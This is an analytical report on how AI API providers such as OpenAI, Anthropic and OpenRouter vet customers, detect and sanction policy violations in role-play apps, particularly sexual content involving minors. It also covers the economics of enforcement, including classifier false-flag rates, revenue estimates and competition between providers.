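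Over time, Anthropic has given itself more discretion in enforcing its rules. Its *Usage Policy* of June 2024 allowed penalties if the company learned that a customer had violated the rules. Now Anthropic need only "suspect" a violation. ConductAtlas also notes that the November 2026 update added warnings to the listed penalties, which gives Anthropic a formal option short of restricting a paying customer's access.

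The commercial terms let Anthropic suspend an account over a suspected breach, but require it to make reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer fixes the problem. A role-play app could, for example, add a filter and resume its purchases. To end the contract over a serious breach, Anthropic normally has to give the customer 30 days' notice and let it correct the breach within that time.

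Under the terms, Anthropic also does not waive a right by delaying its enforcement. It could tolerate explicit chats for a year, collect the fees and then suspend the account under the same clause it could have used on the first day. The customer could not rely on the year of tolerance as permission.

OpenRouter's refund rules, however, give it a small incentive to ban customers who break its terms, because it keeps their unused credits. It refunds unused credits when it closes an account for other reasons. But for a regular customer, those credits are likely to be worth less than the fees on future purchases.

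A customer's contract may also set different rules from the public ones. OpenAI can exempt specific partners from certain restrictions after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. It gives national security work as an example, but the clause is not limited to that field. Anthropic's policy describes tailored restrictions only for certain government customers. A large role-play company would therefore have a clearer route to negotiating an exception with OpenAI, although it would have less need of one for adult fiction.

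## How providers find and stop violations

A provider can question customers when they sign up, but after that it relies mostly on software to check their traffic and on staff to review what the software flags. If the staff confirm a violation, the provider may notify the customer, impose a penalty and consider an appeal.

### Vetting at sign-up

A new customer has no traffic to examine, so the provider knows little beyond what it learns by asking. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested how much five model developers ask before selling API access. They published the results in March 2026 as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*.

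Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked testers "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and card details. Anthropic was the only company to ask what the testers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

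PIRG had not disguised its plans. da Costa reports in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that it signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", so anyone who read the customer's name would have had reason to ask whether children were involved. WISPIRG's *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), an email from one of the group's state branches, concludes that practically anyone with a credit card can buy access.

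OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against those it finds breaking them, and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. A classifier is software that sorts text into categories, such as permitted and prohibited. The checks OpenAI described begin after a customer starts sending requests, so its reply does not contradict what PIRG found about sign-up.

The test shows that four of the developers asked little, but it doesn't show how well any of them would have policed the chatbots later, because a test chatbot generates very little traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic also allow products for minors, so building one on their models did not in itself violate their policies, although it would have violated Google's.

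Anthropic's questions are a modest safeguard because customers can lie, but Anthropic can compare their answers with their traffic. If an account opened for a customer-service tool starts sending thousands of character descriptions, Anthropic has reason to look more closely. Cross told Futurism that, in the companies' place, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. A provider could keep a similar list of role-play apps, noting whether each one allows explicit chats and how it checks ages.

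Some providers check customers' identities. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that in April 2025 OpenAI was planning to require a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted certain future models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned company to return under another name, but it does not show what the company is building.

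Sign-up questions are less useful when role-players bring their own API keys. Thousands of SillyTavern users could each truthfully answer "personal use", and the provider would not learn from their answers that they all use the same app.

### Automated checks

A provider can see much of each role-play chat because each request includes the character description and the recent conversation. A classifier can therefore examine a scene in context and detect when a chat that began innocently has turned explicit.

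A provider that checks only the start of each conversation can miss violations, because a model's behaviour can change as the conversation grows. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* describes PIRG's most recent toy tests, in which two toys at first responded as if to a child but lost that context over time and eventually talked about sex. One toy's responses began to deteriorate after about 20 minutes, and the other's after 30 to 40.

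The provider cannot see the app itself. It does not know whether the user passed an age check, whether the site labels a character as adult, or what the same person writes to a model hosted elsewhere. A user may mention homework or a birthday in the chat, but that is weak evidence of age because the user may be playing a character.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among the company's detection tools. Hash-matching compares an uploaded image with a database of known abuse images, so it doesn't help with a newly written story. For text role-play, OpenAI has to rely mainly on software that interprets language.

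Apps can run the same kind of check before a request reaches the model. OpenAI offers customers a free moderation service, which includes a category for sexual text about people under 18. Apps can combine the result with information OpenAI lacks, such as a user's past warnings.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be mistaken even if the classifier is fairly accurate. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 role-play requests, of which 0.1 percent sexualise a minor, and its classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 900 requests and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 92 percent of its flags would be mistaken. These numbers are illustrative.

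| | Violating requests | Permitted requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8 percent. With v for the share of requests that violate the rule, c for the share of violations caught and f for the share of permitted requests wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are right is

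vc ÷ (vc + (1 − v)f).

Catching every violation would raise the share of flagged requests that are real violations to only 9 percent. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent, because permitted requests are so numerous that they account for nearly all the mistakes.

Janitor AI alone sent about 2.3 million requests a day through OpenRouter in August 2026. At the rates in the example, that traffic would produce about 25,000 flags a day, about 23,000 of them false. The flags would be split among several providers, but each would still have to pay people to review its share or let software decide.

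A ban on all explicit chats is much easier to enforce. Adult content made up 15.4 percent of role-play tokens in the 2025 OpenRouter study. If the same share of a provider's role-play requests were explicit, about 94 percent of the requests flagged by a classifier with the same error rates would be explicit. Anthropic, which bans sexual fiction about adults, should therefore find it easier to identify an app that regularly breaks this rule than one that occasionally sexualises minors.

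Providers can also look at several requests together. Because the app resends the history, one prohibited scene may appear in dozens of requests and be flagged repeatedly. Repeated flags on the same chat are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. The requests contain the same character description, and a description that causes one false flag will probably cause another. If the errors were independent and 0.1 percent of chats broke the rule, about 89 percent of chats flagged in two requests would be genuine violations. Correlated errors would lower that share.

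### Fiction with ambiguous ages

The example also assumes that every request either clearly breaks the rule or clearly does not. When a story leaves a character's age unclear, two reviewers could disagree about whether a scene involves a minor. This makes a classifier's accuracy hard to measure, since developers normally measure it against human judgements.

Permitted stories can also share many words with prohibited ones. A married couple might reminisce about meeting at school, or a family drama might include both a child and a romance between the parents. A sensitive classifier will flag some of these stories, but making it less sensitive would let more real violations through. Because sexualising minors is so serious, a provider has good reason to accept many false flags, even though they create work for its reviewers and inconvenience innocent customers.

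Rules against sexual content involving minors are harder to enforce when a provider allows sexual fiction about adults. Anthropic's policy prohibits explicit scenes whatever the characters' ages, so a reviewer can establish a violation before deciding how serious it is. OpenAI has no general ban on sexual fiction about adults, so for many scenes a reviewer has to determine the characters' ages to know whether there is a violation.

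### Human review and stored chats

According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company's human experts review possible child exploitation only after a classifier flags it. In the example, the 100 violations that the classifier missed would not reach the experts this way.

OpenAI also investigates reports from users and outsiders, but these are less likely to uncover violations in role-play, because the only person who sees a private chat with an invented character is usually the one who asked for the text. On a social network, by contrast, the recipient of an abusive message can report it. Outside testers can find some of the violations that users don't report. For example, OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy after a PIRG report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

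How much a reviewer can examine depends on what the provider keeps. OpenRouter sorts the providers it lists into three groups:

- **Zero retention:** the provider does not routinely store text after processing it.
- **Safety retention:** the provider may keep prompts and replies from any request, but only to prevent abuse.
- **Other:** the provider keeps data for a stated period and may use it for training.

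OpenRouter customers can send their requests only to zero-retention providers. These providers can still run a classifier on a request while handling it, and a role-play request may contain much of the chat. But if the classifier flags a request, the reviewer may have no earlier conversations from that account to show whether the scene was an isolated case.

A provider can compensate by stopping more requests as they arrive. Under its rules on cyberattacks, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests from zero-retention customers and may return an error if one looks suspicious. The same approach could work for sexual content, but the software would have to decide without a human reviewer, which is risky if most flags are wrong.

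By default, OpenRouter's records leave out the text users write, but OpenRouter keeps its activity logs even if a customer asks it to delete them. If a provider reports a prohibited request, the logs should help OpenRouter find the account that sent it, but OpenRouter may have to rely on the provider for evidence of what the request contained.

### Identifying the person behind a request

A reviewer may be certain that a chat breaks the rules but not know who wrote it. If an app sends all its traffic from one account, the provider can identify the app company but not the individual users. An aggregator adds another company between the provider and the app.

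End-user identifiers solve part of this problem. With each request, the app sends a code that stays the same for a given user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which produces a string that does not reveal the original. OpenAI can then connect a user's requests without learning the person's name, and the developer can work out which user OpenAI is asking about.

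OpenRouter has a similar system. According to its *User Tracking*, an app can label each request with a user code, which OpenRouter combines into a hashed identity for providers that require one. It never passes on the original code. If the app sends no code, all its users share a single identity, and a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account.

The route a request takes therefore determines how precisely a provider can act. The OpenRouter routes in this table go to a provider that requires an identity.

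| How the user reaches the provider | What identifies the user to the provider | Who loses access if the provider blocks that identity |
|---|---|---|
| App's account with the provider, no user codes | The app's account | Everyone on the app |
| App's account with the provider, user codes | A code for each user | One user |
| User's own key from the provider | The user's account | One user |
| App's OpenRouter account, no user codes | One hashed identity for the app | Everyone on the app |
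| App's OpenRouter account, user codes | A hashed identity for each user | One user |
| User's own OpenRouter key | A hashed identity for that user's account | One user |

A provider that requires these identities can block one OpenRouter customer without cutting off the rest of OpenRouter's traffic. A provider that requires no identity may be able to tell only that a request came from OpenRouter, and would then have to ask OpenRouter to find the customer.

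The codes do not reveal a user's age or whether two accounts belong to the same person. They also depend on the app's cooperation. OpenAI recommends but does not require them for products where individuals talk to a model, and OpenRouter also makes them optional.

OpenRouter also lets organisations register and deactivate their users' codes, but deactivating a code does not stop that user's requests. An app that wants to ban someone still has to do it in its own software.

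### Notifying the customer

When anyone tries to create or upload child sexual abuse material, OpenAI reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. OpenAI also bans the person if they use its services directly. If they are using another company's app, OpenAI notifies the app's developer and gives the developer a chance to ban them. It bans the developer only if the developer fails to fix "a persistent pattern" of abuse.

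OpenAI bans accounts that try to get its models to write fictional stories placing minors in sexual situations. It reports those accounts to NCMEC when apparent child sexual abuse material is involved.

Warning the developer makes sense when one user among thousands has broken the rules, because banning the app would punish everyone else. A warning also lets OpenAI keep the app's business. OpenAI has not publicly said what counts as a persistent pattern of violations or how long a developer has to fix one, so it can be patient with a valuable customer without departing from its stated procedure.

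When users supply their own API keys, OpenAI has no developer to warn. Someone who connects SillyTavern to OpenAI can therefore expect an immediate ban for the kind of request that would lead to a notice to the developer if it came through a company's app. The app's user may also be banned, but the company has to carry out the ban.

### Sanctions and appeals

Providers can limit a penalty to one reply or one user before they consider closing a customer's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes two such measures for its GPT-5 models. If a user may be violating the rules, OpenAI can delay the reply for additional checks, then release it or stop the request. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it can block the user's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests.

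These measures make enforcement less costly for both the provider and the app, because the provider can block one user without cutting off the app's permitted traffic. The app also has a reason to supply identifiers. Under OpenAI's cyber rules, a customer that does not supply them may temporarily lose access for its entire organisation, while one that does may lose access only for the user concerned.

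For more serious or repeated violations, OpenAI can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. Anthropic's terms allow similar penalties. OpenAI says it considers factors such as the law, the severity of the violation and the customer's record. The list does not mention how much the customer spends, but OpenAI does not present it as complete.

OpenAI's customers can appeal a penalty by email or through its support service, and OpenAI says it will reverse the penalty if the appeal succeeds. However, OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a block caused by a false flag could be lasting.

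In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a user says that OpenAI closed a company's account over alleged child-safety violations and rejected the appeal. The user says the company used the API only for a chat, a search and a recommendation feature on its website, and suspects that someone had stolen an API key. These claims are unverified, and an actual violator would have reason to say much the same. Still, what OpenAI can see is limited, because a request made with a stolen key arrives under the account of the company that owns the key.

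### Poor visibility and deliberate choices

Some violations go unpunished because the provider cannot reliably recognise them. Even a careful review may not resolve the ambiguity of a character in a story, and a provider cannot see an age check on another company's website. Stronger financial incentives would not remove these problems, although they might lead the provider to spend more on reviewers.

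Other gaps result from providers' choices. In the PIRG test, Anthropic asked about intended use and minors at sign-up, which shows that a large developer can do so. Providers also decide whether to require end-user identifiers, whether to offer zero retention and how many flagged chats to review. A provider that collects little information may later have real trouble seeing violations, partly because of its own decisions.

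*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of consumer chatbots, argues that online services often show "willful ignorance" by claiming not to know about child users whom they could identify. The argument applies less directly to API providers, which usually deal with an app rather than its users. It applies better when the app's marketing or chats make a young audience obvious.

A provider that deliberately asks few sign-up questions or offers zero retention is not necessarily trying to protect its role-play revenue. Detailed questions slow down legitimate customers, and businesses with confidential data have good reasons to want zero retention. The same policies would probably exist if nobody used the API for role-play. Revenue is a more convincing explanation when a provider has clear evidence of a violation and treats a large customer more leniently than a small one.

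A public product listing can provide some of that evidence without anyone reading a chat. Google bans products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose makers claimed to use Gemini. The makers may have been lying or may have obtained the model through another company, but Google could search its customer records for their names and ask them about the claim.

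## What role-play traffic earns and what enforcement costs

At 2025 prices, the traffic that Janitor AI sends through OpenRouter earns providers about $800,000 a month. That income would be hard for a small inference host to replace but negligible to a large developer. The decision to enforce also depends on how much a scandal would cost the provider and how likely enforcement is to prevent one, which are both much harder to estimate than revenue.

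### The price of role-play tokens

Aubakirova and colleagues compared what OpenRouter's customers paid for different uses of AI in 2025. The median category cost $0.73 per million tokens, and role-play cost about that much or less. The paper does not give role-play's exact price, so estimates based on $0.73 are more likely to be too high than too low.

The figure combines input and output tokens and includes caching discounts, which providers give when they can reuse their work on text they have already processed. Role-play should qualify for these discounts because much of each request repeats the previous one. The figure excludes requests that customers made with their own provider keys.

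DeepSeek V3 0324 cost OpenRouter's customers $0.39 per million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94. The same number of role-play tokens would have brought in about five times as much revenue on Claude.

The cost of role-play in 2026 is harder to estimate, but OpenRouter's income gives a rough average price per token across all uses. Asplund estimates that in July 2026 OpenRouter was earning $140 million a year, or about $11.7 million a month, on roughly 250 trillion tokens a month. If all of that income came from a 5.5 percent fee, customers were spending about $212 million a month on tokens, or $0.85 per million tokens. Role-play probably costs less than this average, which includes expensive models used for coding.

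Asplund also estimates that OpenRouter's income per token had fallen by about 60 percent since March, as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models. If the price of role-play fell by the same proportion, it would have dropped from $0.73 to about $0.29. That is probably too low, because many role-players were already using cheap models in 2025.

### What the traffic is worth

Codesota's August 2026 snapshot lists Janitor AI with 37.0 billion tokens, which would cost about $27,000 at the 2025 median price. That count almost certainly covers a single day, so 30 days of the same traffic would come to 1.11 trillion tokens and about $810,000.

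The following table estimates what providers earn per month from role-play on OpenRouter at each of the three prices. The last row assumes that OpenRouter's role-play leaderboard for May showed a weekly total.

| Traffic | Tokens per month | At $0.29 | At $0.73 | At $0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor AI, August 2026 | 1.11 trillion | $322,000 | $810,000 | $944,000 |
| Craft, to early November 2026 | 606 billion | $176,000 | $442,000 | $515,000 |
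| SillyTavern, about October 2026 | 422 billion | $122,000 | $308,000 | $359,000 |
| All role-play, May 2026 | about 7.9 trillion | $2.3 million | $5.8 million | $6.7 million |

These are rough figures. Some of the tokens went to free models and earned nothing. The table also leaves out what users pay providers directly, which could be large for Janitor AI.

A similar calculation for 2025 gives a much smaller total. The ten developers with the most open-weight traffic on OpenRouter accounted for 33.8 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. If 52 percent of those tokens were role-play, as the study found for open-weight models in general, the role-play traffic was worth about $12.8 million at $0.73 per million tokens.

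Even that estimate may be too high. Aubakirova and colleagues put role-play at only about 33 percent of the traffic for Chinese open-weight models, which handled 23.3 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens. For both percentages to hold over the whole period, role-play would have to be about 94 percent of the traffic for the other open-weight models. The percentages may cover different months, which would explain the conflict. Using 33 percent throughout lowers the estimate to $8.1 million.

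If role-play traffic stayed at its May 2026 volume, it would be worth about $70 million a year at the 2025 price and $28 million at the lowest price in the table. These totals include closed models, which the 2025 calculation leaves out. They are also based on a recent week's traffic, whereas the 2025 total includes months when OpenRouter was much smaller.

### The aggregator's fee

OpenRouter passes on each provider's price without a markup and charges customers a fee when they buy credits, so the fee does not come out of the provider's earnings. Asplund puts the fee at about 5 percent, but OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists 5.5 percent for standard accounts and 8 percent for business accounts.

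OpenRouter also charges a minimum fee of $0.80, so someone who buys $10 of credits to chat with a character pays a fee of 8 percent. It earns nothing from most people who attach their own provider keys, because standard accounts can use $25,000 worth of tokens a month this way before a 5 percent fee applies.

At 5.5 percent, Janitor AI's traffic would earn OpenRouter about $45,000 a month, or 0.4 percent of its estimated income in July. All role-play traffic would earn it about $317,000, or 2.7 percent. By mid-2026, OpenRouter therefore had little to lose from stricter rules on role-play. It had more at stake in 2025, when role-play's share of its tokens was much larger.

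### How much the income matters to different providers

OpenAI's API was processing about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. Serving all of Janitor AI's OpenRouter traffic would have added only 0.4 percent to that volume. The effect on income would depend on the models involved, but an app of this size is unlikely to matter much to OpenAI's finances.

The same traffic could transform a small provider. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, earned $8.7 million in 2024 from its API and other services for businesses. Janitor AI's OpenRouter traffic would be worth $9.7 million a year at the 2025 median price, enough to have more than doubled that revenue.

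MiniMax has since grown quickly. Its API and business services earned $73.9 million in half a year, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Janitor AI's traffic would have been worth about $4.9 million over the same period, less than 7 percent of that amount. A provider's dependence on one app can therefore shrink within two years if its other business grows.

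No single provider gets all the traffic from an app whose users choose their own models. SillyTavern's most popular model on OpenRouter handles about 11 percent of the app's tokens. A tiny host could still depend on a share of that size, but a provider that cut off the app would lose much less than the totals in the table suggest.

### When enforcement pays

A provider that cares only about money should enforce its policy when the expected saving is greater than the lost profit and the cost of enforcement:

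qL > mV(1 − r) + C

The letters stand for the following:

- **q** is how much enforcement lowers the chance of a costly scandal in a given month.
- **L** is what the scandal would cost the provider, including any fines and lost customers.
- **m** is the provider's profit per token.
- **V** is the number of tokens the customer uses per month.
- **r** is the share of the traffic that remains after the customer complies.
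- **C** is the monthly cost of enforcement, such as staff to review chats.

Suppose an app uses 37 billion tokens a month, about one-thirtieth of Janitor AI's OpenRouter traffic. The provider earns $27,000 a month from it and keeps 40 percent, or $10,800, after paying for computing. Suppose also that a complete ban would end all of this traffic and cost nothing to carry out. If a scandal would cost $10 million, the ban pays for itself once it lowers the monthly risk by 0.11 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one scandal every 77 years.

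If the app uses 37 billion tokens a day, as Janitor AI probably does, banning it costs the provider $324,000 in profit each month. To make up for that, the ban has to lower the monthly risk of a scandal by 3.2 percentage points, which means preventing about one scandal every two and a half years. It can't do this if the risk was already below 3.2 percent a month.

When the potential loss is larger, a much lower risk is enough to justify enforcement. *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (Singh, 2026) reports that in March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in a case about child safety on its platforms. Meta has challenged the ruling. If a provider faced a loss of that size, banning an app as large as Janitor AI would be financially worthwhile once it lowered the monthly risk by 0.09 percentage points. But Meta runs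 its own social networks, and a court might be more lenient with a company that only supplies a model to someone else's app.

### How much profit a ban gives up

The 40 percent margin is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given MiniMax's accounts. MiniMax reported a gross margin of 63.2 percent on its API and business services in 2024 and 69.4 percent in the first nine months of 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service. For MiniMax, these are mostly the computing costs of running its models and don't include the cost of training them.

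The margin on the API and business services has probably fallen since then. MiniMax's company-wide margin was 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026, even though those services brought in 63.4 percent of revenue. If the consumer apps still had their 2025 margin of 4.7 percent, the margin on the API and business services would have been only about 25 percent.

A provider's average margin can also be a poor guide to what it loses by banning a role-play app, because the loss depends on whether other customers want the computing capacity that the ban frees. If the provider has spare capacity that it has already paid for, the ban saves very little, so it loses nearly all of the app's revenue. If it is turning away other customers for lack of capacity, it can sell them the freed capacity and may lose nothing.

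### Filters, reviews and individual bans

A provider can often keep most of an app's traffic by requiring the app to filter out adult content. Adult content made up 15.4 percent of role-play in 2025. If a filter removed that share of traffic from an app as large as Janitor AI, the provider would lose about $50,000 in profit each month. The actual loss would probably be higher, because Janitor AI's role-play is often explicit and users who want explicit scenes may take all their chats elsewhere.

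Rules against sexualising minors should affect far fewer chats, so most of the cost comes from finding those chats. Janitor AI's traffic was estimated earlier to produce roughly 25,000 flags a day. If a reviewer who costs $20 an hour spends one minute on each flag, the reviews cost about $250,000 a month, which is more than three-quarters of the profit from the app.

Better software that cut the false-flag rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the cost of reviews to about $44,000 a month. The last two rows of this table also include an assumed loss of 1 percent of the traffic. In every row, a scandal would cost $10 million.

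| Action | Lost profit per month | Cost of enforcement per month | Reduction in monthly risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an app that uses 37 billion tokens a month | $10,800 | $0 | 0.11 points |
| Ban an app that uses 37 billion tokens a day | $324,000 | $0 | 3.2 points |
| Filter adult content on the larger app | $50,000 | $0 | 0.5 points |
| Review flags for sexualised minors on the larger app | $3,200 | $250,000 | 2.5 points |
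| Review the same app with fewer false flags | $3,200 | $44,000 | 0.5 points |

The provider could raise its prices to pay for the reviews. Recovering $250,000 a month from this app would require an increase of about 31 percent. Aubakirova and colleagues found that usage of AI models depends only weakly on price: a 10 percent lower price corresponded to 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. But they compared different models, and customers may react more strongly when a model they already use becomes more expensive. They also describe hobbyists, who include many role-players, as very sensitive to cost.

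When users supply their own keys, the provider loses very little by banning one user. At the 2025 median price, the 554,000 tokens in the earlier example of a 50-message chat cost about $0.40. Someone who has one such chat every day spends about $12 a month, from which the provider makes about $5. A 15-minute review of the user's appeal would cost about the same. Lost revenue is therefore a poor explanation for why a provider would tolerate a clear violation by one person.

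### Why a dependent host may not enforce

Two providers facing the same risk from the same app can make opposite choices about whether to ban it. Suppose banning an app the size of Janitor AI would cost either of them $324,000 a month in profit and lower the risk of a scandal by one percentage point.

A scandal might cost a large developer $100 million, mostly because business customers would leave. The ban would then save the developer an expected $1 million a month, about three times the lost profit, so the developer should enforce its policy.

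A small host worth $3 million has much less to lose. A scandal could bankrupt it, but its owners normally cannot lose more than the company is worth. Each month, the ban saves them an expected $30,000 and costs them $324,000. To break even, it would have to lower the monthly risk of such a scandal by 10.8 percentage points.

The small host may be even more reluctant to ban the app if it rents its computers on a long contract. It would have to keep paying the rent after the ban, so it could lose most of the $810,000 in revenue. If the app is its main customer, the ban could put it out of business.

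These examples use invented figures for the cost of a scandal and assume that the owners are purely self-interested. Limited liability does not protect managers from criminal charges, which could make even a failing company take child safety seriously. The result also depends on how much of the host's income comes from role-play. A small host with many other customers could afford to lose the app, and those customers might prefer a supplier with stricter rules.

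The inequality also leaves out deterrence and growth. A public ban can persuade other apps to add filters, which lowers the provider's risk without further lost sales. But a growing app may be worth far more next year than its current traffic suggests, which gives the provider a reason to be patient with it.

### Research on revenue and content moderation

Economists have studied similar decisions on social media. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that removes extreme posts only when doing so increases its profit. The paper does not test the model on data from real platforms.

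In the model, each user has a level of extremeness x between 0 and 1 and posts content at that level. Users dislike reading anything more extreme than their own posts but do not mind milder content. If the most extreme content on the platform is at level t, a user's benefit from reading is

v − (t² − x²)/2,

where v is the value of reading content that matches the user's own level. Users also get some benefit from posting, which is greater for more extreme users.

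A simple case shows why a platform might remove some of its users. Suppose v is 0.4, users get no benefit from posting and the platform is free. Without moderation, only users with x above about 0.45 enjoy reading enough to join, which is 55 percent of the population. If the platform bans everyone with x above 0.89, even the mildest users join, so its audience grows to 89 percent of the population despite the loss of the most extreme 11 percent.

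This benefit largely disappears when chats are private, because an explicit chat that other users never see does not drive them away, and banning its author only loses a customer. Liu and colleagues similarly find that a platform moderates only if its users care more about reading other people's content than about posting their own. Their result supports leaving any gain in users out of the inequality, which leaves the risk of a scandal as a provider's financial reason to enforce.

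Role-play apps themselves are closer to the platforms in the model. Janitor AI users create characters for others to chat with, and an offensive character description could put off people browsing the site. The app may therefore have a commercial reason to moderate its public characters, even if it has none to moderate private chats.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in their model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one that charges subscriptions, because it needs a large audience. But when both moderate, the subscription platform is stricter, since users will pay more for a platform with less content they dislike. In the model, the advertising platform's rules are more lenient than would be best for society, and the subscription platform's rules are stricter than would be best.

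Providers that charge by the token fit neither category exactly. Like advertising platforms, they earn more when people use the service more, but a few heavy users can account for much of their income. The model assigns no extra revenue to heavy users, so it can't be used to predict how strict such a provider would be.

The findings on technology are also hard to apply to API providers. In the model, an advertising platform may not want more accurate moderation software, because it can shrink the platform's audience. An API provider that already reviews flagged chats has a clear reason to want it, since fewer false flags mean lower staff costs and fewer wrongly banned customers, but a provider that does not plan to enforce its rules would save nothing.

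Liu and colleagues contrast their approach with a model by Madio and Quinn, in which a platform moderates to attract advertisers who dislike certain content. Business customers could give an API provider a similar incentive. If a bank or a school would leave a provider known for explicit role-play, the provider has a commercial reason to enforce its rules even when all its role-play users are satisfied.

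### MiniMax's own companion apps

A developer that runs its own companion apps can come to depend on them for revenue. MiniMax's app Talkie, called Xingye in China, lets people chat with invented characters that run on the company's models. Talkie and Xingye earned $19.5 million in 2024, or 63.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue, according to the company's draft prospectus.

MiniMax earned this revenue from users of its own apps and from advertisers, not from API customers. About $14.6 million came from advertising, $4.0 million from subscriptions and $0.9 million from in-app purchases.

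MiniMax's largest customer in 2024 paid it $9.4 million. That was more than MiniMax's entire API and business services segment earned, so the customer was probably an advertising intermediary. If so, MiniMax would have had a strong incentive to avoid a scandal, because it could have lost nearly a third of its revenue if that one company stopped buying advertisements.

MiniMax has less revenue to lose from enforcing rules against individual users. Its apps Talkie and Xingye earned about $0.10 a month per active user in the first nine months of 2025, so removing one underage user would cost almost nothing. A strict age check for everyone could cost much more if many adults refused to complete it.

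The two companion apps' share of MiniMax's revenue fell to 35.1 percent in those nine months, mainly because the company's video generator, Hailuo AI, grew quickly. MiniMax no longer reports the two apps' revenue separately. All of its consumer apps together made up 36.6 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the two apps' share must have been lower.

MiniMax's consumer apps had high revenue in 2024 but a gross margin of minus 8.1 percent. Talkie and Xingye accounted for nearly 90 percent of that revenue. Judging by that year's profit alone, MiniMax could have saved money by closing the apps.

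Instead, the company spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, almost three times its revenue. It presumably expected its new users to become profitable later, and fast growth may also have helped it attract investors before its January 2026 stock market listing. A provider may similarly tolerate a role-play app that earns it little or nothing today. In that case, current profit understates what the provider thinks it would lose by enforcing its rules.

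Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in November 2026 after journalists found that the app's characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children, according to Singh. Talkie was rated 18+ but let users state their own age. The case is consistent with the idea that dependence on companion apps weakens enforcement, but doesn't prove it, since MiniMax may simply have had poor safeguards. MiniMax also had more control than an API provider would, because it ran both the model and the app and could have added an age check itself.

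## Whether competition between providers weakens enforcement

When a provider refuses a role-play request, a competitor may answer it and collect the payment. This gives hosts of open-weight models a clear reason to be lenient about sexual fiction, because customers can easily switch hosts. The evidence for large developers is weaker. Role-play on OpenRouter shifted away from closed models during 2025, but the data do not show whether strict rules caused the shift. OpenAI and xAI both moved towards sexual content, but in their consumer apps rather than their API rules.

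### The argument

The argument that competition weakens enforcement has four steps:

1. Switching to another model or provider through an aggregator costs a user almost nothing.
2. A provider that enforces its rules strictly loses role-play traffic.
3. A more lenient provider gains that traffic.
4. Strict enforcement therefore costs a provider income without reducing harm, because the same chats continue elsewhere.

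An example with invented figures for two hosts of the same open-weight model shows how this could work. Each host makes $100,000 a month from role-play before scandal costs. If only one enforces its policy, 40 percent of its role-play business moves to the other. If both enforce, half of those customers accept the rules and the other half quit, so each host loses 20 percent. A lenient host also has an expected scandal cost of $30,000 a month. The table gives one host's monthly profit.

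| | Competitor is lenient | Competitor enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Host is lenient | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| Host enforces | $60,000 | $80,000 |

Each host earns more by being lenient, whatever its competitor does, so both are lenient and earn $70,000 each. They would each earn $80,000 if both enforced their policies. A host with no competitor would enforce, because it would lose $20,000 of business but avoid a $30,000 cost.

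Whether competition weakens enforcement depends on the expected cost of a scandal. If that cost is below $20,000 a month, a host would not enforce even without competition. Above $60,000, both hosts enforce despite competition. Between $40,000 and $60,000, one host enforces and loses some customers to the other, so strict and lenient providers can coexist.

### How easily role-players can switch

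Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied API sales on OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They argue that aggregators increase competition among providers by making it easier to switch between them.

OpenRouter customers can automate switching to another model. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* explains that a customer can list several models in order of preference. If the first model's providers refuse to reply "due to content moderation", OpenRouter sends the request to the next model on the list. One example lists a Claude model first and MythoMax, an open-weight model, second. The customer pays the price of the model that answers, so the provider that refused earns nothing from the reply.

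OpenRouter explains that customers have to turn this feature on because it changes which model answers. OpenRouter might also treat a model's polite refusal to continue a scene as a normal reply, and the user would then have to switch models by hand.

People who use ordinary chatbots have more to lose by switching. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation history among the obstacles to leaving an AI company, because it does not easily move to another. Role-play apps mostly avoid this problem because they resend the story with every message, so a new model can continue it. The user may still miss the old model's style or have to rewrite a custom prompt.

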